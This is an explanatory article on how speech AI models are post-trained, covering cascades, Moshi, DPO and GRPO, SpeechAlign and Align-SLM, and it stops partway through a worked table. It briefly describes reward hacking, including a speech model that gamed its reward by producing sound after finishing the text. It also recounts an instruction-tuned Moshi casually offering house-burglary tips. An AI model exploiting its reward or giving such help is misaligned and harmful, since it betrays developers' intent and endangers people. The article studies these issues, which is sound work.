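# Safety and preference training for AI models that speak

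## How speaking models work and how they are trained after pretraining

A spoken dialogue model is an AI system that takes in speech and answers in speech. Siri, Alexa and the other voice assistants of the 2010s did this for short commands. Current systems hold open-ended conversations because each contains a large language model, a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that users could interrupt mid-sentence. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than a dozen systems that followed within two years.

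Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text and recorded sound, which gives it language and general knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves, including whether it answers the question, how its voice sounds, when it starts to talk, and what it does when someone asks for help with a crime. Nearly all the post-training methods come from text chatbots. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) surveyed those methods in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* and found only a handful of works that had applied them to speech. Papers on speech call most of this work alignment, whether the goal is a nicer voice or fewer dangerous answers, but it is far from obvious that improving the voice makes the answers safer.

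### From a chain of programs to one model

The oldest design, and still a common one, is a chain of programs called a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text language model composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The system also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. Older systems treated the turn as over after about 300 milliseconds of silence, according to Lu and colleagues. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) still rates the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can do all of a cascade's alignment on text. This convenience extends to safety, because if the text model has learned to refuse a request, the spoken system will refuse it too, as long as the recogniser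 transcribed the words correctly.

A cascade is slow to reply because each program waits for the one before it. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) puts the total delay at several seconds, whereas people in conversation reply within a few hundred milliseconds. A cascade also handles speech as separate turns, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the linguistic content of speech from paralinguistic cues, such as emotion and speaking style, and from non-linguistic sound, such as background noise. *TASTE2* (2026) stresses that only text passes between the parts of a cascade. The cascade's language model therefore cannot react to a speaker's emotion or pace. A sarcastic "great idea" and a sincere one produce the same transcript, as do a child and an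 adult asking the same question.

Engineers have made cascades faster. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) describes some whose modules exchange partial results while the user is still talking, and others in which a language model emits control tokens for waiting, responding or interrupting. But the modules are still separate, so everything in the speech except the words is still lost.

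An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that receives sound and produces sound. Developers usually start from a text language model, the backbone, and train it to handle speech, since far more text exists than usable recorded speech. A speech-input model (papers call it an audio LLM or large audio language model) takes in speech but may answer only in text. Spoken dialogue models usually generate text to guide the speech. SpeechGPT, an early example from 2023, writes its entire answer as text before it speaks, so the listener has to wait. Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni produce text and speech on separate channels, with the speech slightly behind, and GLM-4-Voice alternates stretches of text and sound in a single sequence. Arora and colleagues explain that generating text lets the speech draw on what the backbone knows. According to *TASTE2*, the central open question is still how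 much of the backbone's competence survives the conversion to speech. The conversion may or may not preserve the backbone's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A textless model has no text to guide it and learns only to continue sequences of speech tokens, the discrete codes that stand for short stretches of sound. Because it needs only recordings, this approach suits languages that have no writing system. In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) used AI feedback to improve such a model. They report that textless models often repeat phrases, make grammatical errors and drift away from the prompt. They suspect the training task is the cause, because a speech token covers so little meaning that a model can predict the next one well and still become incoherent.

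All these designs can be half-duplex, meaning that the user and the model take strict turns. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. *D2* (2026) distinguishes the two by their unit of interaction. A half-duplex model's unit is a complete user turn followed by a complete reply, while a full-duplex model's unit is a slice of time as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds, and the model takes in and produces sound in every slice. Companies use the label "full-duplex" loosely. Lu and colleagues found that some systems use a separate controller to decide when to speak, while others make that decision within the stream of tokens. They argue that how both kinds actually behave depends heavily on which interruptions and overlaps the training recordings contained.

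### How sound becomes tokens

A language model chooses its next output from a fixed list. For text, the list is made up of words and word fragments. Sound has no such ready-made list, because a recording at 24 kilohertz consists of 24,000 numbers per second with no marks between the words.

One solution is to sort speech sounds into clusters. HuBERT, a network from 2021, learned from unlabelled recordings to represent speech as a series of vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for similar sounds. Lin and colleagues' tokenizer takes 25 of these vectors a second from HuBERT's eleventh layer. A clustering algorithm, k-means, has already divided the space of vectors into 500 groups. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the number of its nearest group, then merges consecutive repeats. Each second of speech becomes at most 25 numbers between 1 and 500, which a language model can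 process much like text. A separate network, called a vocoder, turns the numbers back into an audio waveform.

Many papers call these codes "semantic tokens", but Arora and colleagues object that they resemble phonetic units, the sounds of a language, more than meanings. The codes lose speaker identity and most of the melody of speech, and merging repeated codes also removes how long each sound lasted. The number of clusters is a compromise, because too few give distinct sounds the same code and too many make the codes start to reflect who is speaking.

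The other solution comes from audio compression. A neural codec has an encoder that compresses sound into vectors, a quantizer that turns the vectors into codes, and a decoder that rebuilds the sound. Most quantizers use several layers of codes, a technique called residual vector quantization. The first layer picks the entry in its codebook closest to the vector. The second layer encodes the remaining error, the third encodes the error left after the second, and so on. Suppose the value is a single number, 7.3, instead of a vector, and the first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10. The first layer picks 5, which leaves 2.3. The second layer picks 2 from a codebook of the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and a third layer would encode the remaining 0.3.

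Mimi, the audio codec that Défossez and colleagues built, divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and encodes each frame as eight codes from codebooks of 2,048 entries. That makes 100 tokens a second at 11 bits each, or 1.1 kilobits per second. A transcript of one second of spoken English takes only three or four text tokens. Five minutes of audio would take 30,000 tokens if they were placed in a single sequence, which is why so much of the engineering in this field is about how to arrange them.

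Codec tokens preserve the voice, but it is harder for a model to learn language from them. Mimi's designers therefore trained the first code of each frame to match the output of WavLM, a network similar to HuBERT, so it would carry the phonetic content. This made the first code much better at distinguishing similar syllables but made the audio sound worse, probably because the seven later layers had to compensate for a first layer no longer optimized for sound quality. To address this trade-off, which arises before any post-training, the designers placed the phonetic code beside a separate seven-layer chain and added the two outputs together.

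### Moshi, a model that listens while it talks

Moshi, from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, was the first full-duplex spoken language model to run in real time. Researchers have repeatedly built on it because its weights are public, unlike those of closed products such as GPT-Live and Gemini Live. Moshi's backbone is Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters.

Moshi processes three streams in parallel: the text of its own speech, its own audio, and the user's audio. The streams advance by one step every 80 milliseconds. Each step holds 17 tokens, one for the text and eight for each audio stream. *RetroThinker* (2026) summarizes what happens in a step. A large network, the Temporal Transformer, reads the history of all three streams and predicts the next text token. A much smaller one, the Depth Transformer, uses the result to predict the eight codes of Moshi's voice one after the other.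 The user's eight codes come from the microphone.

Défossez and colleagues call the text stream an inner monologue. Each word appears in it when Moshi starts to pronounce that word. Filler tokens occupy the gaps and make up about 65% of the stream in English conversation. The user's speech has no text stream, because transcribing it live would have meant adding a speech recogniser again. No component tracks whose turn it is. While the user talks, Moshi usually keeps producing codes that decode into near silence, but it can murmur "I see" or interrupt at any step. In theory it can respond after 160 milliseconds (one frame plus one frame of built-in delay), and in practice after about 200. Stivers and colleagues, whom the Moshi paper cites, measured an average gap of 230 milliseconds between human speakers across ten languages.

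In this design, speaking too early, talking over the user and giving a wrong answer are all tokens in the same streams, so post-training to correct one can easily disturb the others. Text chatbots do not have this difficulty.

### Learning by imitation

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in example conversations. Moshi went through three stages of training on audio before it reached instruction data. It first learned from 7 million hours of audio with all speakers mixed in one stream, then from the same audio with software separating one speaker from the rest. It then learned how people overlap in real conversation from Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each party on a separate channel.

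Existing collections of chatbot answers were a poor fit for speech because they were full of web links and bullet points, which can't be said aloud. So Kyutai had a version of Helium write dialogue scripts and synthesised more than 20,000 hours of speech from them, always using the same actor's voice for Moshi and varying the user's voice. Some scripts contain a false premise ("Is the Eiffel Tower in Beijing?") for Moshi to correct. In others the user asks for something unethical and Moshi refuses, so its first safety training consisted of imitating scripted examples.

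Where pretraining ends depends partly on how it is defined. Arora and colleagues count any fine-tuning of the text backbone, including training to refuse requests, as part of the speech model's pretraining, because it happened before the model could process speech. A speech model may therefore inherit safety behaviour from its text backbone without any safety training in speech.

### Learning from comparisons

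A model can learn from comparisons what was wrong with a bad answer, which it can't learn by imitating good ones. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI researchers applied to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). After SFT, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then generates answers and is adjusted to raise their scores. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

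The practice phase usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares each answer's reward with the reward that another network, the value model, predicted. It makes answers that beat the prediction more likely and limits how much a single update can change the model. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Without that penalty, the model can move toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably and get high scores for bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

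PPO takes a lot of memory and compute even for text, because the value model is typically about as large as the language model. Wu and colleagues note that PPO for speech also needs human listeners or a speech recogniser to judge each new answer as it is generated, throughout training.

Direct preference optimization, DPO, removes most of this apparatus. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drifting, and used the fact that its ideal solution has an exact formula: take the original model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward of an answer from the two models' probabilities, apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. The loss for one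 preference pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big), \qquad r_w = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(w)}{p_{\text{old}}(w)}, \qquad r_l = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(l)}{p_{\text{old}}(l)}$$

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns probability p_new to an answer, given the prompt, and a frozen copy of the model from before this training assigns it p_old. The log-ratios r_w and r_l measure how much more or less likely each answer has become. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

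At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, making it about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, making it about twenty times less likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. The weight on this pair also falls from 0.5 to 0.38, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

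The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5, even though the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. A falling loss on pairs of refusals and harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that the model refuses more often. For speech, developers must also choose which of an answer's text and audio tokens to include when computing its probability, as Wu and colleagues did when they trained Moshi on preferences.

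DPO normally works offline, on answers collected in advance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), trains on fresh answers, as PPO does, but drops PPO's value model. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and a reward function scores them all. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. For example, if one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good answer's advantage is +1.73 and each of the others' is −0.58. If all four get the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In DeepSeek's mathematics experiments, a simpler method did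 much better with fresh answers than with stored ones, mainly late in training, when the model had moved away from the version that produced the stored answers.

All these methods need someone to judge which answer is better, and human listening is slow and expensive. AI feedback uses a model as the judge instead. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic replaced human labels for harm with a short list of written principles. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) later found AI feedback about as good as human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue, all in text. Much of the disagreement between people averages out, but a model repeats its mistakes consistently. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse,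 and cites work in which basic AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. For speech, the judge is often a text model reading a transcript, so it cannot judge which voice is better.

### Three aims under one name

In this literature, "alignment" can mean matching representations of speech to those of text. As a goal of post-training, it can also refer to three kinds of improvement. Some researchers want speech that sounds better, with a clear, natural and steady voice. SpeechAlign, an early preference method for speech, is an example. Others want answers that are more relevant, coherent and true, and others want speech that avoids harm. One set of preference pairs may mix all three goals, and improving one can leave the others unchanged. When Lin and colleagues trained their textless model for meaning, its scores for meaning rose, but an automatic score for sound quality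 barely changed.

A conversation in Wu and colleagues' paper shows that a model can converse well and still be unsafe. A user asks Moshi for the best way to break into someone's house to steal something. The version with instruction training alone starts to answer 0.05 seconds after the user stops. In casual, friendly wording, it offers tips on breaking into a house and checks whether that is what the user wants. The reply is prompt, fluent and relevant, but dangerous. After preference training, the model responds just as quickly and speaks for almost exactly as long, but it declines. Timing measures could not distinguish the two replies, and nothing suggests that sound quality measures would.

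Common measures test intelligibility and voice separately. Word error rate tests whether speech is intelligible. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the evaluator counts the substituted, missing and extra words and divides the total by the number of words in the intended text. If the intended text is "please call my brother" and the transcript reads "please call my mother", one of the four words is wrong and the rate is 25%. Speaker similarity tests whether the voice matches the intended speaker. A network converts two recordings into vectors that represent the speakers, and the score is how close the vectors are, with 1 for a perfect match.

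Opinion scores come from listeners. The most common, the mean opinion score, is the average of their ratings of recordings on a scale from 1 to 5. Listeners may rate how natural the speech sounds or, as in Lin and colleagues' work, how meaningful it is. Networks such as MOSNet predict the ratings without listeners, which costs less, but the predictions are not always right. When Défossez and colleagues changed how they trained Mimi, the automatic scores got much worse, but a panel of 20 people found the sound much better.

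The basic measure of harm is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, as judged by a person or another model. A model can reach zero by refusing everything or by being too incoherent to help anyone. Evaluators therefore also need the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a wasps' nest, that the model declines. An incoherent model may score well on this too, because babble is not a refusal, so evaluators must also measure coherence before they can interpret a low unsafe-response rate.

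## Preferences about how speech sounds: SpeechAlign

Preference training was first used in speech to improve the voice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University present *SpeechAlign* as the first work to align speech language models by preference optimization. Their text-to-speech system takes a sentence and three seconds of a person's voice, and reads the sentence aloud in that voice. Because the text is supplied, training can only change how the speech sounds.

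### A gap between two models

The system has two models that share a codec, SpeechTokenizer, which encodes sound in eight layers of codes. The first model, built on SpeechGPT, reads the text and generates the first layer one code at a time. The second, SoundStorm, uses that layer and the voice sample to generate the other seven.

The trouble comes from the second model's training, in which it received only golden tokens, the researchers' name for first-layer codes taken from real recordings. In use, it receives codes generated by the first model, which differ from golden tokens. Zhang and colleagues fed the real and generated codes for 1,000 sentences back into the first model, averaged its internal vectors for each sentence and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The real and generated versions formed two distinct clusters.

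To measure the effect of this, SpeechAlign had the second model produce speech from both kinds of token. Speech from real tokens had a word error rate of 5.9% and a speaker similarity of 0.93, compared with 7.2% and 0.87 for generated tokens. The original recordings had an error rate of 3.4%, so the pipeline loses some accuracy even with real tokens.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the mismatch itself. If the first model generates codes for a wrong word, the second model will pronounce that word however well it handles generated input, and the result will count as a recognition error. The remedy for both the mismatch and the wrong words is to make the first model's tokens more like real ones.

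### Fifty thousand pairs without a listener

The Fudan team built preference pairs without asking listeners to compare versions. They drew 50,000 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with transcripts, and encoded each recording to get its real first-layer tokens. They then had the first model generate its own tokens from each transcript. In every pair, the real tokens counted as preferred and the generated ones as rejected.

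To check this rule, the researchers converted 100 random pairs back into sound and asked people which version was better in quality and in likeness to the speaker's voice. Listeners preferred the real tokens in 71% of the comparisons, had no preference in 21% and preferred the other version in 8%. The rule therefore usually matches listeners' judgment, but if that sample is representative, it picks the version listeners would have rejected in about 4,000 of the 50,000 pairs, and listeners would have no preference in another 10,500.

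The researchers then compared four ways of using the pairs. In chain of hindsight, the model trains on both versions of each sentence, with an instruction to produce high-quality speech before the real tokens and low-quality speech before the generated ones. After training, it is always given the high-quality instruction. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, while PPO uses a reward model that the team trained to score real tokens above generated ones. Best of N uses the same reward model but doesn't change the speech model, which generates several versions of the first layer. Only the version with the highest score goes to the second model.

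The team also repeated the whole cycle with DPO. After each round, the improved model generated new tokens for the rejected side of each pair. The researchers combined these with the previous round's set, which doubled the data to 100,000 pairs, and trained again. They updated only the first model and kept SoundStorm fixed throughout, although they acknowledge that a similar mismatch affects the later layers.

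### Results

The tests used unseen LibriSpeech sentences and VCTK, a second dataset whose speakers do not appear in the training data. The automatic scores are averages over ten runs. Listeners rated speech quality and similarity to the voice sample from 1 to 5, with six ratings for each evaluation.

| | LibriSpeech: word errors (%) | Speaker similarity | Quality rating | Likeness rating | VCTK: word errors (%) | Quality rating | Likeness rating |
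|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.0 | – | 4.40 | 4.06 | 2.4 | 4.33 | 4.60 |
| Starting model | 7.2 | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 8.8 | 3.27 | 3.13 |
| Further SFT | 8.0 | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 9.8 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Chain of hindsight | 7.3 | 0.89 | 3.33 | 3.47 | 10.2 | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Best of N | 8.0 | 0.88 | 3.40 | 3.70 | 7.5 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| PPO | 7.1 | 0.89 | 3.60 | 3.87 | 8.5 | 3.53 | 3.80 |
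| DPO, round 1 | 6.7 | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 | 8.5 | 3.33 | 3.07 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 | 8.0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 | 7.9 | 3.47 | 3.60 |

Three rounds of DPO gave the best result on LibriSpeech, cutting the word error rate from 7.2% to 6.0%. The paper's text gives the drop as 0.8 points, but the figures in its table give 1.2. The final rate is close to the 5.9% that the second model reached with real tokens, though the two tests are not exactly comparable, since real recordings had an error rate of 3.4% in one and 4.0% in the other. In a new plot of the internal vectors, the two clusters had merged into one.

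Word accuracy and listeners' ratings often did not improve together. On LibriSpeech, PPO barely changed the error rate but raised the quality rating from 3.20 to 3.60. Best of N made more word errors there than the starting model, yet listeners preferred it. The first round of DPO reduced errors but did not improve rated quality. On the unfamiliar VCTK voices, PPO was rated higher than every round of DPO but made more errors than the second and third rounds. The paper gives no error bars, so the smaller differences in ratings may be due to chance.

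A fourth round of DPO made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that by then the generated tokens had become so similar to the real ones that the model could no longer learn anything useful from the pairs. They also think the first round helped less than the later ones because its rejected tokens were too obviously bad. The quality ratings fit that account, but the word error rate fell by 0.5 points in both the first and second rounds.

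SpeechAlign's gains came from contrasting good tokens with bad ones. Half of every pair is real speech, so the team tested whether more training on real speech would help by itself. When they gave the starting model further SFT on the same real tokens, errors rose to 8.0% on LibriSpeech and 9.8% on VCTK, and rated quality fell on both. *What Matters in Preference Post-Training of Continuous Autoregressive Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with different data. Its preferred examples were the best of six samples from the model itself, and a version of the model dots.tts trained only to imitate them scored worse than the original.

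Training on 50,000 pairs improved every measure, but 250,000 pairs brought no larger gain. The method also worked on a much smaller first model, with 130 million parameters. One round lowered that model's error rate from 11.4% to 9.3% and raised speaker similarity from 0.87 to 0.88.

### Whose preferences?

No person chose any of SpeechAlign's training pairs, although the paper's full title refers to aligning speech generation "to human preferences". The method treated a token sequence as better because it came from a recording. People only checked 100 pairs and rated the finished models.

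SpeechAlign's abstract of April 2024 uses the phrase "learning from human feedback", and the list of contributions claims a first on that basis. The published abstract instead uses "preference optimization", which is accurate, but the published discussion of related work still describes SpeechAlign as the first work to let codec language models learn from human feedback.

People can't tell which of two lists of codec numbers is better by reading them. They can listen to the resulting speech, but annotators disagree with one another, and collecting tens of thousands of judgements is hard. A rule that needs no annotation and agrees with listeners in most cases is therefore a sensible choice, and people gave the finished models better ratings. Zhang and colleagues also concede that real preference data could work better than their method, since people care separately about sound quality, rhythm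 and timbre.

SpeechAlign's pairs of real and generated audiobook speech can't teach a model which of two good ways of speaking a listener would prefer. A listener might want a warmer voice, a slower pace, or less drama from a bank's phone line than from a novel. The pairs teach the model to produce tokens that look like those of audiobook readers, which is why the SpeechAlign paper compares the method to SPIN, in which a text model learns to tell its own answers from human-written ones. SpeechAlign is best understood as training toward real speech, which is usually what people want.

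None of SpeechAlign's measures tests for harmful content. Word error rate compares the audio with whatever text the system received, so a bomb threat read clearly in a well-copied voice would score as well as a weather report. The paper's checklist answer on safeguards is "NA", on the grounds that the paper poses no such risks, even though the system imitates a stranger's voice from three seconds of audio.

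### Recordings as the preferred side

Other researchers soon doubted that recordings make good training targets. The first version of NVIDIA's *Koel-TTS* paper, from February 2025, argued that real speech has a fundamentally different distribution from tokens that a model generates, which makes DPO less effective. On this view, the gap that SpeechAlign set out to close is harder to close with preference pairs because of the gap itself.

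The alternative is to let the model produce several versions and rank them against each other. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, sampled ten versions of each sentence from a model with 1.15 billion parameters and ranked them by automatic scores. After DPO, word errors fell from 4.5% to 3.0%, speaker similarity rose from 0.635 to 0.667, and a predicted listener rating rose from 3.80 to 4.23. Real recordings scored 0.625 and 4.08 on the last two measures. Since the trained model scored higher than real recordings, it has probably learned some of the scoring networks' quirks, although the researchers report that human listeners also preferred it and that it did better on scores not used in training.

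In *Koel-TTS*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) built their pairs in a similar way but included deliberately hard sentences. A text model wrote 800 sentences full of repeated words and alliteration, and the researchers added 50,000 ordinary ones. Their model spoke each sentence six times for a given voice sample. They ranked the six recordings by character error rate (like word error rate, but counting letters) and by speaker similarity, then paired the best with the worst. Unlike SpeechAlign, they discarded any pair in which the supposed winner was worse on either measure.

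In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested SpeechAlign's rule on two newer systems, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. They trained each system with DPO on pairs in which a real recording was preferred to the system's own output. CosyVoice's word error rate rose from 3.87% to 4.59%, and GPT-SoVITS's nearly doubled, from 9.50% to 18.12%. When they replaced the recordings with speech from a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, the same procedure lowered the rates to 3.27% and 7.54%.

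This is partly because a model trains on recordings only after its own tokenizer has encoded them. For CosyVoice, encoding removed most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility. The synthetic speech kept its advantage, with an error rate of 2.7% before encoding and 2.9% after.

DPO itself may also be at fault. Vu and colleagues found that it made CosyVoice less likely to produce both the winners, which were recordings, and the losers, which were its own earlier speech. The margin between them widened because the losers' probability fell further. No recording in the test sample became more likely. Two related losses that treat winners and losers separately did raise the recordings' probability, and brought small improvements, to 3.73% and 3.76%. But the winners' probability doesn't reliably indicate how good the speech will be. When Qwen3-TTS supplied the winners, their probability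 also fell, and the speech still became clearer.

It is unclear why SpeechAlign succeeded where this replication failed. Its starting model was weaker than CosyVoice, so it had more to learn from the recordings, but GPT-SoVITS was weaker still by its own test and got worse by the most. How strongly training keeps the model close to the original may matter. As printed, SpeechAlign's DPO loss has no β, which is equivalent to a β of 1. Vu and colleagues used 0.1 and did not test 1. When they lowered β to 0.01, CosyVoice's error rate rose to 29.78%. Their study covers two models in English and reports most results without confidence intervals, but noise is unlikely to explain a doubled error rate.

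### From pairs to rewards

From 2025 on, many text-to-speech developers replaced stored preference pairs with GRPO, which scores fresh samples during training. *Align2Speak* (2025) reports that GRPO outperformed offline methods such as DPO even in languages with plenty of training data, and NVIDIA's documentation for its speech software, *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, generally recommends GRPO. The method needs a reward that a computer can calculate for every sample, which is easy for word accuracy but hard for prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech.

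In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a Korean model that had already been trained to sound like a call-centre agent. Their reward was a weighted harmonic mean of two scores, so that a poor result on either would lower the whole. One was based on the character error rate, with a weight of 0.6, and the other was a likelihood score from the speech recogniser Whisper, with a weight of 0.4. Errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system in the comparison, but the pitch flattened until the speech was nearly monotone. A recogniser doesn't need lively intonation to transcribe speech, so the reward did nothing to preserve it.

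Listeners found the model's speech less natural after GRPO. In blind comparisons, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two recordings sounded more natural, and the researchers converted the votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The model scored 1150 before GRPO and 754 after it, below every commercial system in the test. On the usual Elo scale, a 396-point difference means listeners would prefer the earlier version about nine times in ten.

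The team then added speaker similarity to the reward to try to restore some variation. Similarity scores rose, but the error rate jumped to 42.63%. The model often spoke the whole text and then kept producing sound. The researchers call this a partial hack of the objective.

Human judgement worked better when Shin and colleagues went back to the original model and ran three rounds of DPO, each on 200 new pairs that people had labelled. Over the three rounds, Elo went from 1097 to 1190 to 1064, and the error rate fell from 5.80% to 3.60% to 3.30%. Only the second round produced a higher Elo than the original model's, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reward for transcription alone can ruin a voice, but much weaker evidence that a few hundred human choices will improve one. Still, the three rounds used only 600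 pairs in total, compared with SpeechAlign's 50,000, and unlike in SpeechAlign, people chose the winner of each pair.

Developers in 2026 have mostly kept GRPO and widened the reward. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) describes two stages. The first rewards accuracy and likeness to the target voice:

$$s = 0.7\,r_{\text{words}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{voice}}, \qquad r_{\text{words}} = 1 - \frac{\text{WER}}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{voice}} = \frac{\text{SIM}}{0.85}$$

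Both parts stay between 0 and 1. A sample with one wrong word in ten and a speaker similarity of 0.68 gets 0.95 for words and 0.80 for voice, for a combined score of 0.905. A sample with every word right but a similarity of 0.51 scores lower, with 1 for words and 0.60 for voice, or 0.88 combined. The second stage adds the score of a critic that rates how realistic the speech sounds. Before adding the two scores, the developers rescale each by how much it varies within the group of samples, so that neither dominates. They also set a minimum for that variation so that trivial differences don't produce large rewards.

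The reward for *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) has four parts, for correct content, stable duration, natural prosody and diversity. The diversity part directly counters the collapse into one safe way of speaking. Its developers calculate all four parts from the tokens, without generating audio, so each round of sampling takes much less computation. They also leave dialect samples out of the first phase because the basic reward does not capture dialect, and add them later with a separate reward.

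A model can learn to exploit even a wider reward, so some researchers keep one measure out of training as a check. *GROW* (2026) did this with UTMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings, and compared its own reinforcement learning method with GRPO on the same model. Averaged over three test sets, GROW cut the word error rate by 0.458 points and GRPO cut it by 0.269, and both raised speaker similarity. But UTMOS, which neither method had trained on, rose with GROW and fell on average with GRPO.

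Preference pairs are still in use, and one recent design closely resembles SpeechAlign's. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), the preferred sample comes from a stronger system, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, and the rejected sample from the model in training. A pair enters the data only if a further check confirms that the stronger system's sample is more expressive and suits the text better, with a final assessment by Gemini 2.5 Pro. SpeechAlign's researchers, by contrast, checked 100 of their 50,000 pairs to justify using the rest.

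Researchers have begun applying the same approach to spoken dialogue models. In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes one text reply and then speaks it in several ways. The model itself scores each version for emotion, prosody and naturalness, with word error rate as a hard limit, and learns from the versions that beat a plain text-to-speech reading. Because all the versions have the same words, the scores favour better delivery regardless of what the reply says.

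## AI feedback on what the speech says: Align-SLM

Training that improves only the delivery doesn't help a model that speaks clearly but makes no sense. TWIST, a textless model that starts from a text model's weights, often has this problem. After a spoken prompt about someone who "lived among men", one continuation changed the subject to a woman and a pointed word, and ended with "only, easy, only, and".

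In 2024, Lin and colleagues at Amazon and National Taiwan University noticed that TWIST was more inconsistent than incapable, because it sometimes produced a good continuation and sometimes a bad one from the same prompt. Their method, Align-SLM, trains the model to favour the better of its own continuations. A text model does all the judging, although the speech model never handles text.

### From a recording to a preference pair

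The prompts come from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection that SpeechAlign also used. The researchers dropped recordings shorter than six seconds and cut the rest at the word boundary nearest the three-second mark. Earlier work had cut at exactly three seconds, which can split a word and cause transcription errors in what follows.

TWIST continues each prompt five times, with enough randomness that the results differ. Its tokens are cluster numbers, which a text model can't interpret, so a vocoder turns each continuation into sound and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes it. Mistral 7B, an open text model, then reads the text of the prompt and the continuation and gives a score from 1 (very unlikely and irrelevant) to 5 (very likely and highly relevant). Its instructions are to judge how likely the continuation is and whether it makes sense, and they include the line "Don't be too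 strict."

A second metric, auto-BLEU, measures repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a continuation that occur there more than once. "He read it and he read it again" contains seven two-word sequences. "He read" and "read it" each occur twice, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The researchers set the limit at 0.1, because most real audiobook continuations stay below it while TWIST's often exceed it.

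If s is Mistral's score and a is auto-BLEU, a continuation can be

$$\text{chosen if } s \ge s_c \text{ and } a \le 0.1, \qquad \text{rejected if } s \le s_r \text{ or } a > 0.1$$

In the first round of training, s_c is 3 and s_r is 1. Both sizes of TWIST got a 2 more than half the time, so the researchers treated 2 as normal and left those continuations out. When several continuations tie for the highest or lowest score, the program picks one at random. A prompt yields no pair if none of its continuations score s_c or higher, or if none score s_r or lower.

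Take an invented prompt, "The captain opened the letter and", with five invented continuations. The last three columns apply the thresholds of successive rounds.

| Continuation | Auto-BLEU | Score | Round 1 (s_c = 3, s_r = 1) | Round 2 (4, 2) | Round 3 (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read it aloud to the crew, who listened in silence | 0 | 4 | chosen | chosen | left out |
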